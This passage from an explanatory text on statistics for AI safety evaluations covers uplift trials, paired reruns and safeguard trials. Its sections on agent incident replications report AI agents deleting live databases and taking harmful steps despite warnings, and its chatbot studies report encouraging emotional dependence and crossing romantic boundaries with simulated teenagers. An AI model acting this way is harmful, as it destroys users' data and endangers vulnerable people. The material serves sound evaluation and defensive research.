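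The AI group in the real trial had 11 more successes than the internet group in both analyses. Leaving out people who attended irregularly removed two successes from each group, along with 11 failures from the AI group and 10 from the internet group. The P-value fell because of those removals, not because there was more evidence that AI helped. Success could also affect who stayed in the analysis, because the rules kept anyone who completed all five tasks early, however many sessions they had missed.

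The best remedy is to keep everyone in their assigned group and record an outcome for each person. A laboratory trial can do this by counting people who leave as not having completed the task, which is accurate if the outcome is "completed the task during the trial". This would not work for an online test of knowledge, because someone who skips the test may know the answers.

When outcomes are missing, researchers can calculate trimming bounds. Suppose they assign 100 people to each group. In the treated group, 90 finish the trial and 36 of them succeed (40%). In the control group, 72 finish and 18 of them succeed (25%). The simple difference is 15 percentage points, but the treated finishers may include people who would have dropped out if assigned to the control group.

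1. Assume that treatment may persuade some people to stay but never makes anyone leave. Then all 72 control finishers would also have stayed with treatment. Because assignment was random, about 72 of the 90 treated finishers should be people who would have stayed either way.
2. The other 18 stayed only because of the treatment. Nobody knows which 18 they are, so consider the two extremes.
3. If all 18 succeeded, removing them leaves 18 successes among 72 people, or 25%. The effect is then 25 − 25 = 0 points.
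4. If all 18 failed, removing them leaves 36 successes among 72 people, or 50%. The effect is then 50 − 25 = 25 points.

The effect therefore lies between 0 and 25 points, before allowing for sampling error. This range applies only to people who would finish the trial whichever group they were in. Without the assumption about who leaves, the researchers could bound the effect for everyone by supposing that all the missing people in one group succeeded and all those in the other failed, and then the reverse, which would give a range of −10 to 28 points.

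Attendance in the Active Site trial was 83% in the AI group and 84% in the internet group, so there is little to trim. The same method gives bounds of about 16 to 18 points for growing cells. But similar attendance rates do not prove that the same kinds of people attended. Access to AI could have led some participants to stay and a similar number of others to leave, in which case the bounds would be wrong.

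### When controls use AI

Researchers can assign someone to work without AI, but they may struggle to enforce it. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running human uplift studies. One contrasted these studies with drug trials, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. A participant with a phone can open a chatbot in seconds, and many search engines put AI-written answers above their results.

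Suppose that 90% of the AI group use AI, but so do 30% of the control group, and the AI group's success rate is 6 points higher. That is the effect of assignment. To estimate the effect of using AI, divide the people in the trial into three kinds. Since 30% use AI even when told not to, they would use it in either group. The 10% who ignore it when they have access would use it in neither. Assignment changes what the other 60% do. The whole difference of 6 points must come from them, so

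effect of using AI = 6 / (0.9 − 0.3) = 10 points,

on average, for the people whose use the assignment changed. The calculation reveals nothing about the effect on the other 40%.

It also relies on several conditions. Assignment must be random, and nobody may do the opposite of what they are told, using AI only if assigned to the control group. One participant's use of AI must not affect another's success. Assignment must also affect outcomes only by changing whether people use AI. This last condition fails if people in the control group are discouraged by learning that they will have no AI. If that lowers their success rate by 2 points, only 4 of the 6 points come from using AI, and the correct answer is 4/0.6 = 6.7 points, not 10.

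Partial use causes a similar problem. A control participant who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, although the same person might have used it all day in the AI group. The calculation treats such people as unaffected by assignment, so the corrected effect is too large if that extra use helps them.

The correction does not make the evidence stronger. If the 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from 1 to 11 points, the interval for the 10-point effect runs from about 2 to 18. The researchers would need about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many people to match the precision of a trial in which everyone complies.

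Preventing AI use in the control group is therefore better than correcting for it. Active Site gave participants laptops and phones, and blocked AI tools for the internet group on both the devices and the network. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use. Two people in the AI group left before using AI. Correcting for both raises the estimated effect on growing cells only from 13.6 to about 15 points, even if the four are counted as full users.

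Some specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed would monitor controls and remove anyone who breaks the rules. Others suggested an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to using AI without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. Hong and colleagues checked that excluding the four controls did not change their conclusions. In a trial with more rule-breaking, exclusion would reintroduce the bias from dropout, because the controls who secretly use AI may be the most determined or the ones struggling most. An amnesty is still useful, because researchers can keep everyone in the analysis and use the admissions to estimate the 30%.

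Comparing heavy and light users within the AI group is not a substitute for a randomised comparison either. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not detectably more successful at growing cells, and took this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But nobody randomised how much people used it. Participants who were stuck may have asked the AI more questions, which would hide a benefit.

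### When people refuse to work without AI

In early 2025, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that AI tools increased the time experienced developers took to complete tasks by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second study that August with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. Developers submitted a description of each task on their own projects before starting it, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

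This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

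Holding back a task before assignment has a different effect from abandoning it afterwards. Suppose developers have 100 long tasks, which take 10 hours each without AI and 5 with it, and 100 short tasks, which take 4 hours each either way. Across all 200 tasks, AI cuts the average time from 7 hours to 4.5, a saving of 36%.

| What the developers do | Average with AI | Average without AI | Apparent effect |
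|---|---|---|---|
| Submit and finish everything | 4.5 hours | 7 hours | 36% less time |
| Never submit the long tasks | 4 hours | 4 hours | no change |
| Submit everything, but abandon long tasks if they cannot use AI | 4.5 hours | 4 hours | 12.5% more time |

When developers never submit the long tasks, the trial correctly finds that AI does not speed up the short ones. The comparison is fair, but it covers only the tasks that developers were willing to do without AI. Similarly, when some developers refuse to join, the trial covers only those who were willing to take part.

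Abandoning tasks after assignment makes the comparison unfair. In the last row, AI seems to slow people down, although it makes no task take longer, because the average without AI no longer includes the long tasks. In METR's study, too, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thought this was a less serious problem than the missing tasks and developers, but it can reverse the sign of a result.

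The remedies also differ. For abandoned tasks, researchers can follow up every task after assignment and use trimming bounds to account for those that remain unfinished. In the example, developers finish all their tasks with AI and half of their tasks without it. For tasks that developers would finish either way, removing the slowest half of the AI tasks gives a lower bound of no change in time, and removing the fastest half gives an upper bound of 25% more time. The true effect on those tasks is zero.

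Researchers cannot use the trial's data alone to correct for tasks that developers never submitted. METR is considering paying developers more, running shorter and more intensive experiments, and returning to fixed tasks that the researchers choose. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so each person uses AI for all their tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

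METR believes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up, because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expect AI to help most. That is likely, but it depends on those expectations being right, and METR's first study found that developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Trials of dangerous capabilities may have the same problem as novices come to rely on AI, because the people willing to spend eight weeks without it may increasingly be those it would help least.

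### When models change and participants share help

Developers often release or update models faster than researchers can finish a trial. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the study was still being planned, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. In the Active Site trial, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, but only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results.

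If everyone in the AI group switches to a new model at the same time during the trial, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result averages the effects of the two models. Suppose the old model raises the success rate by 4 percentage points and the new one by 16, and a quarter of the attempts come after the switch. The trial would find an effect of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 7 points, which is wrong for both models. If the new model reaches some participants before others, people in the same group get different treatments at the same time, which can also distort comparisons between kinds of people, such as beginners and experienced users.

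Researchers can avoid this if the developer agrees to keep a fixed version available until the trial ends. Otherwise they should record which version each person used and when, and compare AI users with controls in the same weeks. Comparing the AI group before and after the update would mix the effect of the new model with what participants had learned in the meantime.

If a trial keeps to one version of a model, its result may be out of date when it appears. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR, counts four leading models that launched while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmark tests, which developers would still run on every model. Vaccaro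 and colleagues' plan to forecast uplift from benchmark scores would need a similar supply of trials. The co-author's proposal assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which they cannot do once they have let people download the model.

The co-author also suggests a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models came out. It would need new controls too, because people are getting better at using AI and finding information. A control group from 2025 would therefore be a poor comparison for AI users in 2027.

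Participants can also pass on what they learn. If an AI user explains a technique to a friend in the control group, the friend's chance of success rises and the measured effect shrinks. This is called interference. Knowing who used AI does not correct for it, because the friend did not use AI. Active Site put the two groups in separate rooms, blocked messaging and email, and banned homework. It randomised people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions, so the groups did not differ in the time of day they worked.

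In a school or workplace, such separation may be impossible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising whole groups, such as classes, when people within them are likely to share help. This requires more participants, because members of a group tend to have similar outcomes. The sample must grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same group. With classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the trial needs almost twice as many people.

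### How strong the evidence should be

Even a trial with none of these problems can mislead by chance, and researchers disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or missed effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends requiring a P-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual threshold of 0.05 but want at least 95% power instead of 80%, because they think missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, they prefer lenient corrections when a study tests several outcomes.

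The table applies both standards to a task that 6.6% of people complete without AI, as in the Active Site trial.

| P-value threshold | Power | People per arm to detect a doubling | People per arm to detect a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 320 | 32 |
| 0.05 (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 95% | 530 | 53 |
| 0.005 (the guidelines) | 80% | 540 | 54 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 800 | 80 |

The two proposals need almost the same number of people, so a team with about 540 per arm can choose between them. Suppose that researchers run 100 such trials, and AI really doubles the success rate in 10 of them and has no effect in the rest. With Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, they would detect 9 or 10 of the real effects and get about 4 or 5 significant results by chance. With the stricter threshold and 80% power, they would detect 8 and would usually get no more than one by chance. A developer deciding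 whether to add a safeguard should probably accept the extra false positives, but a researcher announcing a general finding about AI and human performance has more reason to avoid them.

The choice of the smallest effect that matters makes a much bigger difference. By Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, the Active Site trial was large enough to detect a fivefold rise but far too small to detect a doubling. If the task were a bottleneck in making a weapon, doubling the number of people who could do it might matter.

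Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers who claim that a model is safe to use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect above a limit chosen in advance. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates on Active Site's core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. This result would pass with a limit of five but fail with a limit of two. Reporting only "no significant difference" would hide this. Under the guidelines, researchers would also report effect sizes and intervals, and use graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" in place of "significant" and "non-significant".

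Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reject formal testing for these studies. In their pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 10 employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed it, and one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who were stuck. After two attempts, a chemical test of the final product counted three successes with AI and two without.

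Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no test is not useful because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the AI system. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Researchers can use observations like this to identify safeguards, such as refusing to give instructions for particular equipment, that they could not identify from a success rate.

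But studies that observe participants in detail still need to measure how large the effect is. Paskov and colleagues point out that developers and governments increasingly use these studies to decide whether to release a model, and those decisions depend on its size. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, not to give up on measuring an average. Hong and colleagues compared success rates and also read participants' conversations with the models to find out why AI helped with growing cells but not with assembling DNA.

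As a rule of thumb for sample size, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the AI group should have about 1/q people, where q is the chance that a real attacker would give up on AI after a failed attempt. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which they consider enough to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. However, an attacker's persistence does not determine how often novices succeed. Even if 1% of novices succeed, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no successes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require 299 people, and the researchers would also need a control group to know whether AI contributed.

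## Running the same model with and without a safeguard

Unlike a participant in a human uplift study, a language model can go through the same conversation twice, once with a safeguard and once without, and the second run keeps no trace of the first. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people cannot do this because they cannot completely forget what they have already thought.

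Running the same model with and without a safeguard removes most of the missing-outcome problem for the model's own output. The researcher decides when the safeguard is on and runs every prompt both ways, so no hidden factor affects both whether the safeguard is on and what the model outputs. Runs don't interfere with each other if each starts from a clean copy, with files and saved memories reset. The treatment is well defined as long as the developer doesn't update the model between runs.

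An output filter reads a finished answer and either blocks it or lets it through. The researcher can therefore see from a single answer what the user would have received with and without the filter. A safety prompt changes how the model writes its answer, so testing it takes two runs and the comparison is less close.

### Why one run of each is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer on one run and a safe one on the next. Each prompt x therefore has a probability of producing a harmful answer without the safeguard, p₀(x), and another with it, p₁(x). The safeguard's effect on that prompt is p₁(x) − p₀(x), which a researcher can estimate as precisely as needed by running the prompt enough times with and without the safeguard.

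We learn much less from a single run in each arm. Suppose a prompt leads to harm 40% of the time without a safeguard and 30% of the time with it. In 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of such pairs of runs, only the run with the safeguard will be harmful, so the safeguard will seem to have caused harm even though it lowered the risk for that prompt.

### The paired estimator

To measure the average effect, the researcher runs each of n prompts K times with the safeguard and K times without it. For prompt i, let Dᵢ be the share of harmful runs with the safeguard minus the share without it. The estimated effect is the average of the Dᵢ, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the Dᵢ divided by √n.

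Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 prompts once in each arm.

| | Harm with safeguard | No harm with safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without safeguard | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| No harm without safeguard | 10 | 900 | 910 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The rate of harm falls from 9% to 4%, an effect of −5 percentage points. D is −1 for 60 prompts, +1 for 10 and 0 for the other 930, so

SE = √[(0.07 − 0.05²)/1,000] ≈ 0.0082,

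where 0.07 is the share of prompts whose outcome differed between the arms. The 95% margin is 1.6 points either side. With a separate sample of 1,000 prompts in each arm, the standard error would be √[(0.09 × 0.91 + 0.04 × 0.96)/1,000] ≈ 0.0110 and the margin 2.1 points. The researcher would need about 1,800 prompts per arm to match the paired result.

Pairing helps because some prompts are dangerous in both arms. If harm in the two arms were unrelated, only about 4 prompts would be harmful in both, not 30. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain a "free" reduction in variance and recommends pairing wherever practical.

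Repeating the runs can narrow the margin further. The variance of the estimate is

[Var(p₁(x) − p₀(x)) + E(p₁(x)(1 − p₁(x)) + p₀(x)(1 − p₀(x)))/K]/n.

The first term measures how much the true effect varies between prompts, and the second measures the randomness of individual runs. Only the second shrinks as K grows. Suppose the first term makes up a third of the variance in the example. Ten runs of each prompt per arm would cut the margin from 1.6 to 1.0 points, but no number of repeats would bring it below 0.9. Running 10,000 different prompts once in each arm would take the same number of runs and give a margin of 0.5. Repeats are therefore most useful when good prompts are scarce, or when the researcher needs to know the effect on one particular prompt.

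Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of individual runs usually accounts for most of the noise in the comparison. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis doesn't pair their answers by question. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

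### A safety prompt for teenagers

Three studies from autumn 2026 show what reruns can establish. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before a conversation. They used it to tell the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17. They also instructed the chatbot to encourage the user to seek support from trusted people, avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, and refuse harmful requests.

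Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. For example, a teenager might accept an offer of help in one version and turn it down in another. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. The researchers ran the scenarios on 18 chatbots with and without the prompt, producing 32,555 conversations. Another model judged the conversations against 22 safety criteria.

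| Failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

Failures fell for all 18 chatbots, so the prompt almost certainly changed their behaviour. It worked best on things it explicitly prohibited, and did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, which a chatbot has to recognise before it can respond. Many of the improved replies were still only partly adequate. For emotional dependence, the share of replies that fully met the criterion rose from about 4% to 18%.

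The overall rates are worst-case figures, because a chatbot counts as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions. In the conversations that compared accepting help with declining it, the failure rates without the prompt were only 19.9% and 23.7%.

The two arms also don't contain exactly the same cases. The simulated teenager responds to what the chatbot writes, so the conversations diverge after the first reply, and a criterion counts only if the relevant situation comes up. The overall numbers were close, at 8,482 applicable cases without the prompt and 8,375 with it. But for the chatbot Mistral Large 4, the criteria on acute harm applied 234 times without the prompt and 287 times with it. Failures fell from 77 to 68, and the failure rate fell from 32.9% to 23.7%. If the chatbot handled all 53 extra cases well, the failure rate among the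 other 234 would be 29.1%, and the prompt's effect on them would be 4 percentage points instead of 9. Dropout causes the same bias in trials with people. Reporting failures per scenario, whether or not the situation came up, would avoid this bias.

The study also compared this prompt only with no added prompt, so its results cannot separate the effect of stating the user's age from the effect of the instructions, or show how much a vague request to be careful would have achieved.

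### Changing one thing in an agent's environment

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) designed the comparisons in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* to isolate a single cause. They studied incidents involving AI agents, models that can use software tools to do things like delete files or send payments. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. The report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work using the same database as the live site.

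The researchers rebuilt the situation offline in two versions that differ only in which database the software tests use. In one, the tests share the live database, and running them wipes it. In the other, they use a temporary database. The difference in harm rates is the effect of the hazard, the shared database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it.

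AI agents built 108 such replications of 96 incidents, and the researchers ran five models on each. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it. A program checked the final state of the files, accounts and messages to decide whether harm had occurred, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion or on the model's description of what it did.

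Most conditions had three runs per model, which is too few to estimate a rate for one incident. One replication produced harm in 1 of 3 runs at first and in 12 of 30 when the researchers repeated it. Even 15 runs without harm are consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 20%.

The researchers then tested safeguards on the replications in which each model had caused harm most often. They followed every tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database.

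| Change | Runs with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of the same length | 83–98% |
| Note stating the hazard only | 58–82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |

The neutral note shows that extra text alone does not prevent the harm. It also controls for regression to the mean, since replications chosen for their high rates of harm might have produced less on a second attempt anyway. Harm stayed high with the neutral note, so the much lower rates with the full warning are strong evidence that its content made the difference. Using such a warning in practice is harder, because the researchers already knew the hazard when they wrote it, while a developer would have to identify it before an agent caused any damage.

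Reruns can also help explain a single event. The researchers took 208 harmful runs, stopped each just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the history unchanged and five times with each edit made on its own. In 118 of the 208 cases, at least one edit counted as removing the cause. This required harm in all five unchanged repeats and in none of the five edited ones, so 118 is probably an underestimate. In 42 cases, even a warning immediately before the step did not stop the model from taking it.

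### Counting what a safeguard costs

A safeguard can reduce one kind of error by causing another. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*. They showed 27 models satellite and aerial images from 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. In half of the images, every building was intact. For each image, they changed only the sentence before the question. Naming the place shown raised false alarms from 7.4% to 12.6%, an increase of 5.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 7.5). Adding the date of the disaster raised them to 21.6%.

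The effect of the place name depends on how well known the disaster is, and it ranged from −2.9 points for one disaster to 28.6 for another. Images of the same disaster are therefore not independent evidence, so the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole disasters rather than individual images.

They then tested common safeguards against the combined effect of place and date, which was 14.5 points in this part of the study.

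| Safeguard | Remaining effect on false alarms | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to rely only on the image | 3.3 points | Detection of real damage falls by 21.3 points |
| Withhold reports of damage below 95% confidence | 4.0 points | Detection falls by 20.8 points, and 26.2% of cases get no answer |
| Withhold answers that change when the place and date are added | 0, by design | 16.5% of cases get no answer |
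| Take a majority vote of the 27 models | 12.3 points | False alarms without a place name fall by 6.5 points |

Among 100 intact and 100 damaged sites, the instruction to rely on the image would prevent about 11 false alarms caused by the place and date, but the model would miss about 21 more damaged sites. With 1,000 intact sites and 100 damaged ones, the instruction would prevent about 112 false alarms for the same 21 misses. Whether it is worthwhile therefore depends on how common damage is and how much worse it is to miss a damaged site than to send a team to an intact one. An evaluation that measured only the main effect would not show this trade-off, and its results would strongly favour the instruction.

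The remaining effect can also shrink because the model gets worse in the comparison condition. Asking models to list visible damage before answering reduced the effect by 5.0 points, but 1.5 of those points came from a rise in false alarms when the prompt named no place. Safeguards can also reduce task completion. In the replications of agent incidents, requiring a simulated user to confirm actions eliminated harm, but one model then completed only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence.

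### Comparing whole products

Researchers outside a company often cannot switch one feature on and off, so they compare finished products. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations with simulated users in a suicidal crisis. They tested eight configurations: the companion app Replika, three characters on the companion app Character.AI, and four general-purpose chatbots. They tested each configuration ten times with each of the same six personas at each of two stages of crisis.

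The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, and the general chatbots averaged 5.0. This is good evidence that the apps behaved worse under the test conditions, but it does not show why, because the products differ in their underlying models, training, system prompts and filters. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot determine which of these differences is responsible.

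Some comparisons within the study narrow down the possible causes. The three Character.AI characters used the same default model, and each showed at least five harmful behaviours in 85.0% to 92.5% of its conversations. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was 10.0%, so the choice of character explains little of the gap. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, had a rate of 82.5%, higher than Replika's 76.7%, so a product can have a high rate without being designed for companionship. To find the cause, a company would have to rerun the conversations while changing one part of its product at a time.

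### When another model judges the answers

Running a model twice takes much less work than having experts read thousands of answers. The studies of teenagers and companion apps both used a language model to judge the answers. Its ratings are surrogate outcomes, and a safeguard can change how accurate they are.

Suppose chatbots fail 40% of the time with or without a safety prompt, and the judge never marks a good reply as a failure. Without the prompt, the judge catches 90% of failures. With it, the replies contain more reassuring phrases, and the judge catches only 70%. The measured failure rate would drop from 36% to 28%, although the true rate would still be 40%. Running more conversations would reduce the random error in these measurements but not the error caused by the judge.

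In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose using expert labels on a small random sample of answers to convert the judge's scores into predicted expert ratings. They then test on a further sample from each condition whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, they either recalibrate the judge for that condition or decline to report that condition's level of performance.

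They tested this with five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts. Intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. After calibration with trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of configurations correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer. It also flagged a deliberately unhelpful configuration on which the calibration failed. However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the test shows that a cheap model can stand in for a more expensive one, but not that either agrees with human experts.

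Mock and colleagues compared their judge with clinicians on 30 conversations. The judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied. Only 58 ratings compared how well a chatbot had handled a situation, and agreement on those was moderate (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% in the share of failures that a judge catches would require clinicians to identify about 60 real failures in each arm, which means labelling about 150 replies per arm if the failure rate is 40%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was also one of the 18 chatbots in the study. This could bias the ranking of chatbots, but it matters less for comparing each chatbot with itself.

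For the companion apps, experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their agreement with those definitions doesn't show that the judge applied them correctly to the conversations.

### When the outcome depends on a person

Rerunning a whole conversation requires someone to reply to the chatbot, so researchers simulate the user. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager in *SAFE-Teen* "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no adolescents checked it.

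Realistic wording is also not enough to estimate the safety prompt's effect on real teenagers. Without the prompt, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 points more common when the simulated teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it. With the prompt, the difference was only 1.6 points, so the prompt reduced these failures by 16 points more among those who declined. Its average effect would depend on how many real teenagers decline help, which can't be inferred from scenarios the researchers chose.

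Researchers can avoid simulating a person by fixing the conversation up to a certain point and comparing only the next reply. This isolates the safeguard's immediate effect, but the safeguard may have prevented the fixed history from occurring. For example, a safety prompt might stop a chatbot from encouraging dependence in its second reply. A test that starts from the tenth message, written by a user who is already dependent, would miss that benefit. Letting the conversation run from the start can capture it, but only if the simulated user reacts as a real one would.

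People who want to cause harm may also adapt to a safeguard. In the agent replications, checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits, let harm through in 26 of 730 runs. For some of these replications, the researchers wrote variants to get around the defence, and harm then occurred in 98 of 352 runs. These variants test only the workarounds the researchers thought of.

Finally, a harmful reply doesn't always harm the person who reads it. A teenager might ignore bad advice, or get it from another chatbot after a refusal. A company can rerun the model's side of a real conversation, but not the teenager's. To measure a safeguard's effect on real users, the company again has to compare different people.

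## Measuring what a safeguard changes among real users

A company that wants to know how a safeguard affects real users first has to decide what to compare it with. Suppose 10 people in a million would come to harm if a chatbot did not exist, 16 if it had no filter, and 12 if it had one. The filter's effect is 12 − 16 = −4 cases per million, while the effect of releasing the filtered chatbot is 12 − 10 = +2. The company can truthfully report that its filter prevents harm, even though releasing the filtered chatbot causes some. A human uplift study of an unfiltered model, like the Active Site trial, compares the 16 with the 10.

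A trial also needs to define "no safeguard", because developers train most models to refuse some dangerous requests, which leaves less for a filter to prevent. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of deploying one conversational system rather than another from the effect of a single feature of the conversation. Randomly switching a safety prompt on and off measures the first effect. If the prompt makes the chatbot both warmer and quicker to suggest a helpline, researchers cannot tell from the trial which change helped.

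### What to assign and what to count

The company can switch the filter on or off for each request, account, person or region. Randomizing by request gives the largest sample but can be badly misleading. Suppose the filter blocks every dangerous request when it is on, and is on for a random half of requests. A user who tries three times has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of getting an answer, so the filter stops half of the requests but only an eighth of these users.

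Assigning the filter by account works for people who have one account. Someone with two accounts has a 50% chance of getting the filter on only one of them. They can then use the other, which makes the filter look weaker than it is. The company can try to link each person's accounts, but people who intend harm have the most reason to keep theirs separate. Assigning the filter by region also captures what users pass on to their neighbours, but there are few regions, and they differ in many ways besides the filter.

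The choice of outcome can matter even more. Suppose 10,000 people each want help with something dangerous, and 100 of them would use it to cause harm. The filter blocks 6,000 of them at the first attempt, but 3,500 of those reword the request or find the answer elsewhere. The 2,500 who give up are mostly just curious, and only 10 of them would have caused harm.

| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter | Reduction |
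|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at the first attempt | 10,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Obtained the help | 10,000 | 7,500 | 25% |
| Caused harm | 100 | 90 | 10% |

A company can get the data for the first row from its own logs. The second row requires following people outside its product, and the third may require police or hospital records.

### How many users a rare harm requires

Suppose a harm befalls 1 user in 100,000 during a trial, and a safeguard halves that rate. The usual formula for 80% power gives

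n = 7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.000005)/(0.000005)² ≈ 4.7 million users per arm.

The 1 − p terms are close enough to 1 to ignore. The company would expect about 47 cases in the arm without the safeguard and 24 in the arm with it. If the safeguard prevented only a fifth of the harm, the company would need about 35 million users per arm.

Few companies have that many users, and those that do cannot easily follow them all, but they can concentrate on people at higher risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If all the harm in the example occurred in such a group, the rate there would be 1 in 150, and about 7,000 people per arm would be enough. A company would still have to screen 4.7 million users per arm to find them, but it could limit expensive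 follow-up, such as interviews, to those 7,000.

The screening will make mistakes. Suppose it detects 90% of the people in the group and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Of every 100,000 users, it flags 135 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Because the false alarms dilute the harm, the trial now needs about 59,000 people per arm. The trial also misses any harm among people the screening never flags. The company has to assign people to an arm when it first flags them, before the safeguard acts, because a safeguard can change what users write and so who gets flagged later.

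### The case against withholding protection

If a company has good reason to think a safeguard prevents suicides or attacks, withholding it from people to count the deaths is hard to defend. Users may not know they are in a trial, and the victims of an attack never agreed to take part.

The main reply is that the company may not know whether the safeguard works. A chatbot that answers every mention of sadness with a helpline number might drive away people who would otherwise have accepted help. Without a comparison, the company could keep a harmful safeguard in place for years.

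The number of people who go without the safeguard can also be small. With hundreds of millions of users, a company could protect almost everyone and hold out about 3.1 million, instead of running two equal arms of 4.7 million. If the safeguard works as expected, the holdout would have about 16 cases that the safeguard could have prevented. In a population of a billion, it would prevent 5,000 over the same period. This comparison favours a trial only if the result will decide whether the company releases the safeguard.

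A stopping rule further limits the harm to people in the trial. An independent committee reviews the results partway through and ends the trial if the evidence is already strong. The committee needs a strict threshold, because testing at the 5% level at five points in a trial raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. One common rule is to stop early only if P is below 0.001. Under this rule, the trial with 4.7 million people per arm would usually stop at the halfway point if the safeguard prevented 90% of harm. If it prevented half, the trial would stop then only about a tenth of the time, so the rule mainly protects people when the benefit is large.

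A trial that compares two safeguards leaves no one unprotected, but the difference between them is usually smaller than the difference between a safeguard and none. If one prevents 50% of harm and the other 60%, the trial needs about 71 million users per arm. It also cannot show that either safeguard is better than none.

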